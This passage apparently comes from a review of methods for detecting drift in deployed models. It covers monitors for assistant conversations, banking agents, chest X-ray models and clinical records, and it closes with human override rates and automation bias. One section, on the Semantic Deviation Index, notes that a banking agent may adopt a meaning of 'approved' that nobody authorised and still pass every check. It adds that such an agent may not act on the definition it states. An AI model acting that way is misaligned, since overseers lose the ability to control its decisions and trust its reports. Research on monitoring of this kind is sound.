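The cheap tests are still useful for deciding when to run an expensive one. If a service changes about once a year, an operator who has 200 questions with known answers could run them whenever a cheap test raises an alarm, instead of every day. Chauvin and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement, but it would miss any harm caused by something other than a change to the model, such as new facts or new kinds of customer.

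### Monitors for a single conversation

A model can also drift within one long conversation, for example by no longer following an instruction it received an hour earlier. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) presents a drift detector for AI coding assistants. The detector compares each user message with 25 sentences describing good working habits and 35 describing bad ones, such as writing a password into a file. The drift score is the message's average similarity to the three closest good sentences minus its average similarity to the three closest bad ones.

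Compass does not read the assistant's answers, so its scores would stay the same if the supplier replaced the assistant with a much worse one and the user typed the same messages. It is better described as a detector of risky requests than as a detector of model drift.

The evidence for Compass is also thin. Wang wrote 100 test messages, half of them risky, and no assistant actually deteriorated in the test. The AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.84 as Wang improved the sentences and the embedding. It reached 0.92 after Wang reworded ten of the messages that Compass had misjudged and added them to the list of bad habits, which, as Wang acknowledges, contaminates the test. The abstract reports an AUC of 0.83 on separate messages from real sessions, but in the section describing that test, Wang writes that the figures will follow. Wang has not yet studied how Compass performs over time with real users.

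Wang also tested whether showing the alerts to an assistant improved its behaviour, using 20 risky messages and six models. The average score rose by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is well within chance. Of the four behaviours scored, only resistance to inventing past agreements improved significantly (p-value of about 0.03), and that improvement would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests.

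Bi-predictability, from Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, does use the model's answers. Let S be the conversation so far, A the model's reply and S′ the next message it receives. Then

P = I(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

where H is entropy and I is the information that the conversation and reply together give about the next message. P cannot exceed 0.5, and a sudden move in either direction suggests that the exchange has lost its usual structure. The calculation uses only the frequencies of tokens.

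Hafez and colleagues had a small Llama model converse with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. After 30 normal turns, they inserted contradictions, changes of topic or irrelevant remarks at fixed points. The measure detected the disruption in all nine trials per condition, but with so few trials, that result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 66%. It also means little without a false-alarm rate, because a monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored the same. The disruptions were abrupt and artificial, and the Llama model itself did not get worse.

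P tracked structure more closely than quality. It correlated significantly with embedding similarity in 29 of 34 test conditions, but with a judging model's scores in only 15. This is because P is calculated from entropy, which depends on how often each token occurs, not on what it means. If a model swapped "approved" and "declined" throughout its answers, P would not change as long as the other party's messages stayed the same.

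Conversation monitors performed poorly in a stricter test. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) set the alarm thresholds so that at most 5% of drift-free sequences would trigger an alarm. In a replay of recorded sessions, the best configuration detected 6.7% of the planted changes, barely more than the false-alarm rate. In live dialogues, most measures caught at most 11% within 33 turns. Most configurations of another measure exceeded the 5% limit at every threshold, because the dialogues meant to be stable deteriorated on their own. One detector needed 40 turns to establish a baseline before it could raise an alarm, but the first planted change came at turn 34.

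### The Semantic Deviation Index

Banks are beginning to use AI agents that carry out a task across several computer systems, and those systems may define the same word differently. *Agentic AI Governance in the Reasoning Layer* (Doyle-Spare, 2026) gives the example of "approved" in corporate lending. In the credit-risk system, it means that a loan is within the bank's risk appetite. In the system that monitors loan conditions, it means that the borrower has not breached any, and in the collateral system, it means that the loan is adequately secured. An agent working across all three has to choose a meaning before it acts, and it may choose one that nobody at the bank authorised and still pass every later check.

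Doyle-Spare, an independent practitioner, proposed a measure of this problem in a 2026 consultation response to the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision. The Semantic Deviation Index would compare the agent's working definition, Sₐ, with the authorised one, Sₒ, before the agent acts:

SDI = D(Sₐ, Sₒ), on a scale from 0 to 1

If the index exceeded a tolerance chosen by the bank, the software would halt the agent until someone confirmed the definition.

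The proposal does not specify D, which could be, for example, an embedding distance or a comparison of formal definitions. That choice would largely determine whether the index worked. Suppose the authorised definition is "within risk appetite and adequately secured" and the agent's is "within risk appetite or adequately secured". The agent would approve loans that meet only one of the two conditions, yet the definitions are only 0.08 apart by the word-count distance used above. The bank would also have to find out which definition the agent uses, and a language model may not decide by the definition it states when asked.

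Doyle-Spare says nobody has yet validated the index in a deployed system, so it has no known false-alarm or miss rate. The paper calls for experiments that plant wrong definitions in multi-agent systems and measure how far the errors spread and how much the results depend on the tolerance.

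## Historical data: how models aged and whether drift measures tracked it

Researchers can use historical data to replay a deployment. They train a model on data up to some past date, freeze it, and run it on the cases that came afterwards. Because the correct answers to those cases are already known, the researchers can measure the model's real error month by month. If they also run a drift monitor on the same cases without the labels, they can compare its alarms with any rise in error that followed. The changes in such data occurred naturally rather than being introduced by an experimenter.

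*DRIFT* (2026) applies the first half of this design to malware that uses algorithms to generate new domain names for reaching its operators. The study trained three detectors of these names on data from one year and tested them on every later year up to 2025. Detectors trained on 2017 data missed a substantial share of the algorithms that appeared later. Detectors trained on 2023 data had low error rates at first, but these rose rapidly within a year or two.

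A model's error can rise because later cases are harder for any model, rather than because the model has aged. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud detectors on four successive periods. The original detector's F1 score fell from 0.27 in the first period to 0.20 in the fourth. A detector retrained on the third period fell by about the same proportion, from 0.30 to 0.22. Newer training data helped a little throughout, but most of the decline seems to have come from the cases. The steepest drop coincided with a fall in the fraud rate from 3.49% to 3.13%, and F1 tends to fall when fraud becomes rarer, even if the detector separates fraud from ordinary payments just as well.

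### How 128 models aged

The founding study of how models age is *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). It used 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 US airports, closing prices of 11 large US companies, patient delays at four outpatient clinics, and temperature and humidity in Basel. The researchers trained four standard types of model on each dataset (a penalised linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network), giving 128 model-dataset pairs.

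For each pair, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Every simulation picked a random date t₀, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data starting dT days later. The measure of ageing was the ratio

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the mean squared error. A ratio of 1.5 means that the squared error has grown by half since training. Vela and colleagues plotted the ratio against the model's age, with moving curves for the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. They observed degradation in 91% of the pairs.

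In some pairs, the error rose gradually, at most in proportion to the model's age, and occasionally fell again. In others, the model worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. One neural network stayed accurate for a year before its error rose sharply, while a linear regression trained and tested on the same data stayed accurate throughout. A monitor of the inputs alone would have given the same reading for both models, so no alarm threshold could have been right for both.

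Vela and colleagues call a third pattern "increasing unpredictability". The median error stayed reasonably low, but the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles grew or fluctuated. In an invented example, the middle half of one-month-old models might have error ratios between 0.9 and 1.2, and the middle half of two-year-old models between 0.7 and 3. The typical old model would be about as good as a typical new one, but an old model would be much more likely to perform badly.

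This pattern is a spread in the errors of many simulated deployments, though it is easy to mistake for rising output variance. Measuring the errors requires labels, and an operator with one deployed model has only one error value at any time. The charts also do not track the spread of the models' outputs, so they cannot show whether output variance would have risen before the failures, as the theory of critical slowing down predicts.

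Vela and colleagues also found that errors sometimes bunched around a few values, which they compare to the strange attractors of chaos theory, states that a complex system keeps returning to. But the 20,000 deployments were drawn from a few years of data, so many share almost the same test period, and that alone may explain the bunching.

They support the comparison with plots of how much each input contributes to the prediction, but these plots come from models retrained at successive dates, whereas a frozen model's weights do not change. In the model of patients' waiting times, the average age of the waiting patients raised the prediction at some training dates, lowered it at others, and sometimes had no effect. Concept drift may have caused this, or three months of training data may have been too little to estimate the effect well.

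### What the 91% covers

The 91% figure does not estimate how many deployed models degrade, because Vela and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model explained 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome at the time of training. They also left out datasets with gaps or abrupt changes in the outcome. The first choice tends to raise the figure, since a model that starts well has more performance to lose than a poor one, while leaving out abrupt changes tends to lower it, since that is when degradation is most likely. The study excluded those changes to find out whether models degrade when nothing looks wrong.

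The 128 pairs are also far from independent. Of the 32 datasets, 26 cover flights or shares, and delays spread between airports while share prices tend to move together. Running 20,000 simulations makes each curve smoother but adds no history, since a ten-year record contains only ten separate years to train on. Most of these outcomes are also known within a day or so, so an operator could simply count the errors, which the bank waiting two years for loan defaults could not do.

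Like the fraud scores, the ratio reflects both the model's ageing and changes in how hard the cases are to predict. If a share price doubles, a 1% prediction error produces four times the squared error, so rising prices can make a model appear to be getting worse unless the researchers rescale them. Comparing each old model with one newly trained for the same test period would separate the effect of ageing from that of difficulty.

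Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a phenomenon of its own, which data drift can trigger but not entirely explain. For a frozen model f, that cannot be literally true. Its expected error is

E[loss(f(X), Y)]

averaged over the joint distribution P(X, Y). If f stays the same, a lasting rise in this average requires a change in P(X, Y). Their results do show that the harmful change may be invisible in a plot of the outcome over time, and that the same change can ruin one model and spare another.

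### COVID-19 and chest X-rays

The pandemic caused a large, well-dated change in the patients arriving at hospitals. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested drift monitors using 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, and a model that detects 14 conditions. Their most sensitive monitor combined a compressed version of each image with the model's outputs and used MMD to compare recent cases with earlier ones. It detected the first wave of COVID-19 after a delay, but the model's AUC, averaged over the conditions, barely changed.

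Kore and colleagues take this as a reason to monitor drift as well as performance, since counting mistakes would not have revealed that the patients had changed. For an operator who wants to know whether the model got worse, the result looks like a false alarm, though an average over 14 conditions can hide a decline in one of them. When they artificially raised the share of patients from one hospital site, the overall scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for single conditions were more likely to change.

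Detection depended heavily on the number of images. In a test that increased the share of male patients, the monitor raised no alarm with 500 images, and the p-value stayed above 0.1 for every size of shift. With 4,000 images, it raised an alarm once the increase reached 40%. A large hospital takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months. Detection also varied by patient group. With 4,000 images, the monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in patients over 65. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference.

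Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, followed nine findings separately. They collected all 90,581 chest X-ray studies that Massachusetts General Hospital could retrieve from July 2019 to June 2021, trained a model on the first three months, and used the next three as the reference window. Their monitor, MMC+, compares the last 30 days with the reference in three respects: the information stored with each image, the image's appearance, and the model's outputs. For each component c, it computes a distance ψ and expresses it in terms of how much that distance normally varies:

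MMC+ = Σ α_c · (ψ_c − ζ_c) / η_c

Here ζ_c and η_c are the mean and standard deviation of the distance within the reference period, and the weights α_c add up to 1. An ordinary month scores around zero.

Merkow and colleagues used Cantelli's inequality to set the alarm threshold without any examples of drift. Under this inequality, a quantity with mean 0 and variance 1 exceeds T with a probability of at most 1/(1 + T²), whatever its distribution. Limiting that probability to 1% gives T = 9.95, which they rounded to 10.

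MMC+ climbed in March 2020 and stayed high until the data ended. It crossed the threshold about 27 days after Massachusetts declared a state of emergency, a plausible delay for a 30-day window. Changes in the model's performance were mixed. The table shows how often the AUC for each finding stayed within three standard deviations of its reference average.

| Finding | Usual AUC when MMC+ was below 10 | Usual AUC when MMC+ was 10 or more | What happened to the AUC |
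|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 71.1% | 4.9% | Fell and stayed low |
| Lung opacity | 82.5% | 10.0% | Rose from May 2020 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 90.7% | 38.5% | Rose slightly |
| Other pleural findings | 97.9% | 48.7% | Rose, then dipped |
| Pneumonia | 90.7% | 50.7% | Rose slightly |
| Edema | 84.5% | 81.0% | Moved both ways |
| Support devices | 100% | 83.6% | Moved both ways |
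| Pleural effusion | 100% | 88.5% | Moved both ways |
| Pneumothorax | 100% | 100% | Fluctuated, as it had before |

Merkow and colleagues describe a high MMC+ as a "sensitive but not specific" indicator of performance shifts. The published rates fit 97 windows below the threshold and 452 above it, so sensitivity and specificity can be calculated. If each finding in each window counts as one case, MMC+ was high in 96% of the cases with unusual performance (sensitivity) but low in only 26% of the cases with usual performance (specificity). The 96% is less impressive given that MMC+ was high in 82% of all windows. An alarm that went off in a random 82% of windows would have had a sensitivity of about 82% and a specificity of about 18%.

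Unusual performance was still much more common when MMC+ was high (44% of cases) than when it was low (9%). But unusual performance could be better or worse than normal. Cardiomegaly and lung opacity made up almost half of the unusual cases under a high MMC+, and the model got worse at one and better at the other. A low MMC+ did not guarantee normal performance either, since the AUC for cardiomegaly was outside its usual range in 29% of the windows below the threshold.

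The decline for cardiomegaly has a plausible cause that could be found without labels. The share of front-to-back views, in which the beam enters through the patient's chest, rose from under 20% before the pandemic to over 40% by mid-2020. The heart looks larger in these views, which makes an enlarged one harder to recognise. A radiologist who saw that share rise could have guessed which finding would suffer, but could not have guessed it from the combined score.

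Merkow and colleagues also ran two p-value-based monitors on their data, including the MMD test that Kore and colleagues used. Both regularly crossed their alarm thresholds when no substantial shift had occurred. As with the KS test, a large sample can make trivial changes statistically significant. MMC+ avoids this problem by measuring the size of the difference.

The labels in this study came from a language model that read the radiologists' reports. It was accurate for most findings in earlier tests, but if radiologists wrote their reports differently during the pandemic, that could have changed the measured AUC.

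### Changed blood tests

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, looked for smaller changes in the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted death in hospital within two weeks, and their monitor applied MMD to the model's outputs. The monitor detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. It did detect changes in how often doctors at another hospital ordered two other blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. These changes were associated with a 0.12 drop in the model's AUC for patients with respiratory diseases.

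Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but a 14-day moving window revealed one in April 2020. Detecting the largest disruption in the data therefore depended on the choice of window.

Whether one shift counted as harmful depended on the performance measure. When Subasri and colleagues moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, its AUC for younger patients rose by 0.07, but the area under its precision–recall curve fell by 0.26. The second measure depends on the share of patients flagged as high-risk who die. It also falls when deaths are rarer, so the two results can both be correct.

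The margins of error in this study come from retraining the model five times with different random starting weights. They do not account for the small number of patients in some groups, so the largest declines, such as 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system, are less certain than they appear.

### Is the correlation weak?

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest and colleagues cite two studies for their claim that drift metrics correlate only weakly with performance loss. Neither measured a correlation. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed machine-learning engineers. Practitioners in both studies complained of frequent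 false alarms. A weak correlation would produce false alarms, but so would a badly chosen threshold, even if the correlation were strong.

Studies that compared drift scores with performance disagree. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) reviews several of them. One found a correlation above 0.60 between the error of general-purpose time-series forecasting models and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one dataset must move to reproduce another. At 0.60, the distance would account for 36% of the variation in error. Other studies found that distance measures did not reliably estimate accuracy on images, and that shift-detection scores predicted performance poorly on tabular data.

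The correlation of 0.60 holds across datasets, but *Severe but Harmless* points out that an operator needs one that holds within a single deployment. For example, electricity demand might lie close to a model's training data and be easy to forecast, while hospital admissions lie far from it and are hard to forecast. Distance and error would then rise together from one dataset to the other. But if the weeks of hospital admissions farthest from the training data were no harder to forecast than ordinary weeks, the hospital could not use distance to predict when its forecasts would be worse.

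*Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports correlations of −0.24 and −0.48 between a shift score and the performance of two models, and concludes that greater drift predicts worse performance. Each correlation is calculated from six pairs of conditions, too few for even a correlation of −0.8 to be significant at the 5% level. The score measures how much the correlation between features and labels has changed, so calculating it requires the labels that a drift monitor is supposed to do without.

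There is better evidence that a large shift can do little damage. *When to Trust a PFN* examines four datasets, on hospital readmissions, bank marketing, credit default and US census records. Five standard detectors all distinguished the new data from the old with an AUC of at least 0.9, yet the loss of accuracy stayed below the researchers' threshold for harm. They explain that harm depends only on how the shift changes the share of cases the model gets wrong. A detector responds just as strongly when a shift only rearranges the cases the model gets right.

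However, the researchers set their limit for harm at 4.84 percentage points, based on the size of their test samples. A lender might set it lower, because a credit model whose accuracy drops from 90% to 86% makes 40% more mistakes but would still count as unharmed.

The opposite case, in which a model gets worse with little visible shift, is harder to document in historical data because researchers tend to pick periods when something obviously changed. The clearest example in this group comes from simulated data, in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, where precision fell without a reliable alarm. The monitor raised occasional alerts among its 22 features, but they appeared even before the drift began and did not track its size.

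### Rebuilding the shift on old data

Instead of a drift score, Leest and colleagues propose to estimate the damage itself, by reproducing current conditions on old records that already have labels. They call this counterfactual model testing, and it has four steps:

1. The operator logs how the data pipeline behaves, such as the share of users whose records fail to match or the age of the latest activity data.
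2. Software imposes the same faults, at the same rates, on the old labelled records.
3. It reweights those records to match the current mix of users, relying on features that the faults have not affected.
4. It runs the model on the altered records and scores the predictions against the old labels.

Repeating the test with one fault removed gives an estimate of what repairing that fault would gain.

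They tested the method on real datasets into which they introduced faults. The table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the fault was missing data.

| Data | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Counterfactual testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve benchmark datasets | 3.38 | 2.55 | 5.79 | 1.70 |
| Music subscribers | 13.45 | 4.87 | 6.27 | 2.95 |
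| Loans | 6.71 | 1.80 | 1.61 | 1.46 |

The "no change" column also shows how far accuracy moved, which was 6.71 points on average for the loans. The advantage over assuming no change depends on the performance measure. For the loan model's F1 score, assuming no change was more accurate than every other method in the table.

A twelve-week replay of the music service shows that the size of a fault can be a poor guide to its effect, and so to which fault to repair first. In week 6, the step that matches users to their profiles failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have gained little. A change in how payment methods were coded did the most damage that week. By week 12, the data on listening activity had become increasingly stale, but refreshing them would have lowered the F1 score.

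The method works only for faults that the operator has noticed and can reproduce, and the researchers knew about every fault because they had introduced them all. It also takes the relation between inputs and answers from the old records, so if that relation changes, it scores the model against outdated labels. This may be why it missed the sharp decline in week 8, although Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause.

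### Too few failures to calibrate an alarm

To measure how well a drift score tracks harm, researchers need many separate episodes, some harmful and some not. They need about 29 independent episodes for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the 5% level, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. The chest X-ray studies each contain one natural episode, the same pandemic. The 452 high readings of MMC+ come from 30-day windows, each sharing 29 days with the next, so they cover only about 15 separate months, all after the same event. Merkow and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from one hospital and one dominant event, and note that hospitals rarely share data on other events.

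Credit data have the same shortage. *CredWise* compares its training period with only two later years, and only one of the twelve features it lists, credit utilisation, ever passed the usual alarm level. Two years are enough to illustrate a relation between drift and loss but too few to measure it.

Healthy periods are also scarce. Merkow and colleagues report that MMC+ raised no false alarms in 234 windows before the emergency. But the test had 713 windows, more than 18 months of test data can supply. At least 165 of them must come from 2019, when the researchers were collecting the training data and the reference data that define what MMC+ treats as normal. The evidence that MMC+ raises no false alarms on new data therefore covers about ten weeks, too short a time to include a summer holiday, a new scanner or an ordinary flu season.

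Thresholds chosen afterwards make monitors look better than they would have been. Merkow and colleagues searched for the best threshold in hindsight and got 11.7 when they dated the start of the drift to the emergency declaration or up to 15 days later. When they dated it 30 days later, they got 19.3, and the monitor made no mistakes. An operator in January 2020 could not have known either number. Their threshold of 10 is fairer because its formula uses no pandemic data, but they chose the formula and the 1% limit after the events they studied. A limit of 5% would have given a threshold of 4.4. Subasri and colleagues likewise tuned the p-value that triggered model updates and the length of the data windows for a simulated deployment covering March 2019 to August 2020.

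Historical replays also leave out how people respond to the model's predictions. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, point out that a drop in a model's technical performance may not harm patients if clinicians already override the predictions that have stopped being useful. A model can also stay accurate but stop helping because staff no longer act on its alerts. Old records of inputs and outcomes would show a decline in the first case but not in the second.

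## Studies of human overrides as a warning signal

Many organisations have a person check a model's recommendation before acting on it. A loan officer may approve an applicant whom the model would decline, and a doctor may dismiss the software's warning about a prescription. The override rate is the share of recommendations that people reject or change. Measuring it requires no labels, yet it can respond to concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because reviewers may have information about the right answer that the model lacks. For example, a loan officer who hears that a large local employer is about to close can start turning down its staff that week, about two years before the resulting defaults would reach the bank's records.

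Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Disagreement* that hospitals waste the information in overrides by treating them as a failure to comply. An override records that an expert preferred a different action for a particular patient. In one of their examples, a patient has told the doctor about not taking a medicine, but the chart does not show this. However, the override rate depends on the reviewers as well as the model, so it can also change when the reviewers do.

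### Guidance from bank supervisors

For 15 years, US supervisors told banks to treat overrides as evidence about the model. Joint guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve (OCC, 2011) described overrides as a sign that a model has limitations or "is not performing as intended". It added that a model often needs revision if the override rate is high or if overrides consistently improve performance. The guidance did not define a high rate.

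Overrides that consistently outperform the model's recommendations are better evidence of a problem with the model than a high override rate. They point to errors that loan officers can see, whereas a high rate may only mean that the officers are cautious. But a bank cannot tell whether the overrides did better until it knows how the loans turned out.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter dated April 17, replaced that guidance. On the same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the 2011 document and older guidance on credit scoring. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not mention overrides, so the guidance no longer singles out a high override rate as a warning, though US banks may still track overrides. It says only that feedback from users can improve future development and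 that a model that no longer performs as expected may need adjustment or redevelopment. It sets no enforceable standards, applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative AI and AI agents.

Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, a reference page that reflects European practice, recommends that banks set a maximum acceptable override rate for each model, act when overrides exceed it, and record the reason for each override, if possible from a fixed list. A maximum does not flag a model whose override rate stays low because reviewers have stopped looking for errors.

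### Drug-safety alerts

Much of the evidence on overrides comes from hospital software that warns doctors about allergies, duplicate drugs and dangerous combinations. These systems mostly apply fixed rules, so they show what override rates look like when the software is not deteriorating. Singh and colleagues cite a systematic review in which the rates ranged from 46% to 96%.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found a rate near the top of that range in two Saudi hospitals. The software produced more than 4.4 million alerts, including 323 for every 100 medicines ordered for inpatients. Staff overrode 95% of them and gave no reason for 37.7%. An override rate that high is almost useless as a warning of further decline, because it could rise by only five percentage points even if every alert became worthless.

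A high override rate does not show whether the software or the prescribers are at fault. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 alerts about drug interactions at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings, but prescribers still accepted only 40%. Reviewers checked 496 overrides and judged 68% of them appropriate. In the rest, prescribers had exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. If those proportions held for all the alerts, prescribers would have rightly overridden about 41% of them and wrongly overridden about 19%. The true split may differ, because the 496 overrides came from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often.

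An accepted alert may also be wrong. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reviewed 382 alerts for 20 medicines whose alerts doctors frequently overrode, and judged only 28 of them clinically relevant. Doctors had not overridden 182 of the alerts, so at least 154 of those were irrelevant.

The override rate also covers only the warnings that appear. If the software fails to warn about a dangerous combination, there is nothing to override. A model that flags high-risk patients has the same gap, since the reviewer gets no recommendation to override for the patients it misses.

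### Why the rate moves when the model does not

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two ways staff might come to ignore alerts: cognitive overload, from too much work or too many uninformative alerts, and desensitisation, from seeing the same alert repeatedly. Singh and colleagues say earlier research identified both workload and repetition as causes of alert fatigue.

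If overload is the cause, the override rate should rise in busy weeks and fall afterwards. If desensitisation is the cause, the rate should rise slowly over months, which is also what an operator would expect from a model that is gradually going out of date.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study in UK hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study compared different nurses at a single point in time and relied partly on self-reports, so it does not establish that the extra alerts caused the overrides.

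Timing can also affect overrides. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for some other purpose. Moving the same alert to a better moment might therefore reduce overrides even if the rule behind it stayed the same.

Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types according to their cause. Only two of them point to a problem with the recommendation itself.

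| Type | What happened | Does it suggest a wrong recommendation? |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something that the record omits | Yes, because of a missing input |
| Judgement | The clinician has the same information and disagrees | Possibly |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but has no time to act | No |
| Protocol | The clinic's rules require something else | No |
| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to act | No |

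In an example from Singh and colleagues, 35 of 50 doctors do not start a recommended heart-failure drug because they are unsure how to manage it. The recommendation is right, but the override rate is 70%, and a system that learned from these overrides would stop recommending the drug. Clinicians do not label their overrides by type, so Singh and colleagues propose inferring the type from each clinician's pattern of decisions. They have not yet reported results from testing the method.

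### Splitting the override rate

The effects of the model and the reviewers can be written separately:

P(override) = P(override | wrong) · P(wrong) + P(override | right) · P(right)

Here "wrong" and "right" describe the model's recommendation. The operator observes only the left-hand side, while the right-hand side has three unknowns: how often the model is wrong, how often reviewers catch its errors, and how often they reject correct recommendations.

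Suppose the bank's model is wrong in 5% of cases and loan officers catch 60% of its errors. The error rate then doubles to 10%, but the officers have grown used to accepting recommendations and catch only 30% of the errors. They also override 2% of the correct recommendations, down from 4%.

| Share of all cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 5% | 10% |
| Correct overrides | 3% | 3% |
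| Errors that get through | 2% | 7% |
| Mistaken overrides | 3.8% | 1.8% |
| Override rate | 6.8% | 4.8% |

When the model's error rate rises from 5% to 10% and the share of errors that officers correct falls from 60% to 30%, correct overrides stay at 3% of cases. The total override rate falls, but the share of applicants who receive a wrong decision because an officer accepted an error rises from 2% to 7%.

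If the officers had stayed as attentive as before, the model's decline would have raised the override rate from 6.8% to 9.6%. But the rate would also have reached about 9.6% with no change in the model if a manager had urged caution and the officers had begun to override 7% of correct recommendations instead of 4%. Even when the model is the cause, a test at the 5% level would need about 1,500 cases in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

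Each extra percentage point of model error changes the override rate by P(override | wrong) − P(override | right) percentage points. In the bank's case, with attentive officers, the change is 0.56 points. If hospital staff override 97% of bad alerts and 90% of good ones, the change is only 0.07 points, so even a large increase in bad alerts would barely change the override rate.

### How often reviewers catch a wrong recommendation

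The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Experimenters usually measure it by showing people recommendations known to be wrong, which estimates how likely people are to override a wrong recommendation, P(override | wrong).

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. The 27 radiologists saw a deliberately incorrect AI rating in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. However, people may defer to bad advice from any source. In another experiment the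 paper describes, all the advice came from people, and wrong advice reduced accuracy whether or not the experimenters labelled it as AI advice.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) also measured how accurate clinicians were without AI help. On cases where the AI was inaccurate, they were right 62% of the time alone and 50% with its advice. Withholding predictions raised their accuracy on these cases to 55%, but made them miss more true cases overall. It would also disrupt the override rate, because clinicians cannot override predictions they don't see.

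Agreement with a wrong recommendation is not always automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which doctors made 5,264 diagnoses with the AI's prediction on screen. The prediction was wrong in 120 cases, and the doctor's diagnosis matched it in 93 of those. The doctor's unaided diagnosis had been right in only 12 of the 93 and wrong in the other 81. Those 81 cases were evidently hard for both people and software, which limits how many errors even an attentive reviewer would catch.

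In all three medical experiments, reviewers were right in at most about half the cases where the AI was wrong, so the 60% in the bank example may be too high. The AI in the pathology trial was wrong only 2.3% of the time, and doctors who used it corrected 477 of their own diagnoses and became less accurate on 32. A model can therefore be very useful even when people rarely catch its mistakes, but their overrides will then be a poor indicator of any decline.

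A monitor that only counts decisions can also miss a change in the size of errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. Of these changes, 29 were right and 38 were wrong, so about 7% of all assessments had a wrong change. Time pressure did not alter that 7% but appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

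The rate also depends on who does the reviewing and how much effort a correction takes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that 9.0% of responses from the general public followed incorrect AI advice, compared with 3.9% from cadets at the US Military Academy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Requiring reviewers to explain every override could have the same effect.

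Laboratory results may exaggerate automation bias among professionals doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In several of the nine, the participants were online workers hired for tasks in which they had no stake. The evidence was much weaker or absent when domain experts did realistic tasks. But expertise does not always prevent automation bias, since the mammography experiment found it in radiologists reading mammograms.

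### When clinicians act on the prediction

Clinicians' trust in a model can also make patient outcomes less useful for monitoring it. If a model predicts that a patient will develop an infection and the doctor gives antibiotics, the patient may stay well because the treatment worked or because the prediction was wrong. As with the applicants whom the bank turns down, no one can observe what would have happened otherwise.

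Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, studied monitors that use only untreated patients. They apply a form of CUSUM to test whether the relation between predicted risk and actual outcomes has changed. They show that this is valid if treatment decisions depend only on recorded information, or if any bias from unrecorded information stays constant. In simulations, they then varied how closely treatment followed the model:

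- With no trust, treatment was unrelated to the prediction.
- With calibrated trust, the chance of treatment equalled the predicted risk.
- With over-trust, doctors treated nearly everyone above 50% predicted risk and almost nobody below it.

Doctors' trust in the model delayed detection substantially when the true risks shifted most among high-risk patients, because the doctors were treating the patients whose outcomes would have exposed the problem. When the risks shifted most among both the lowest-risk and the highest-risk patients, trust had little effect on the time to an alarm and may have shortened it.

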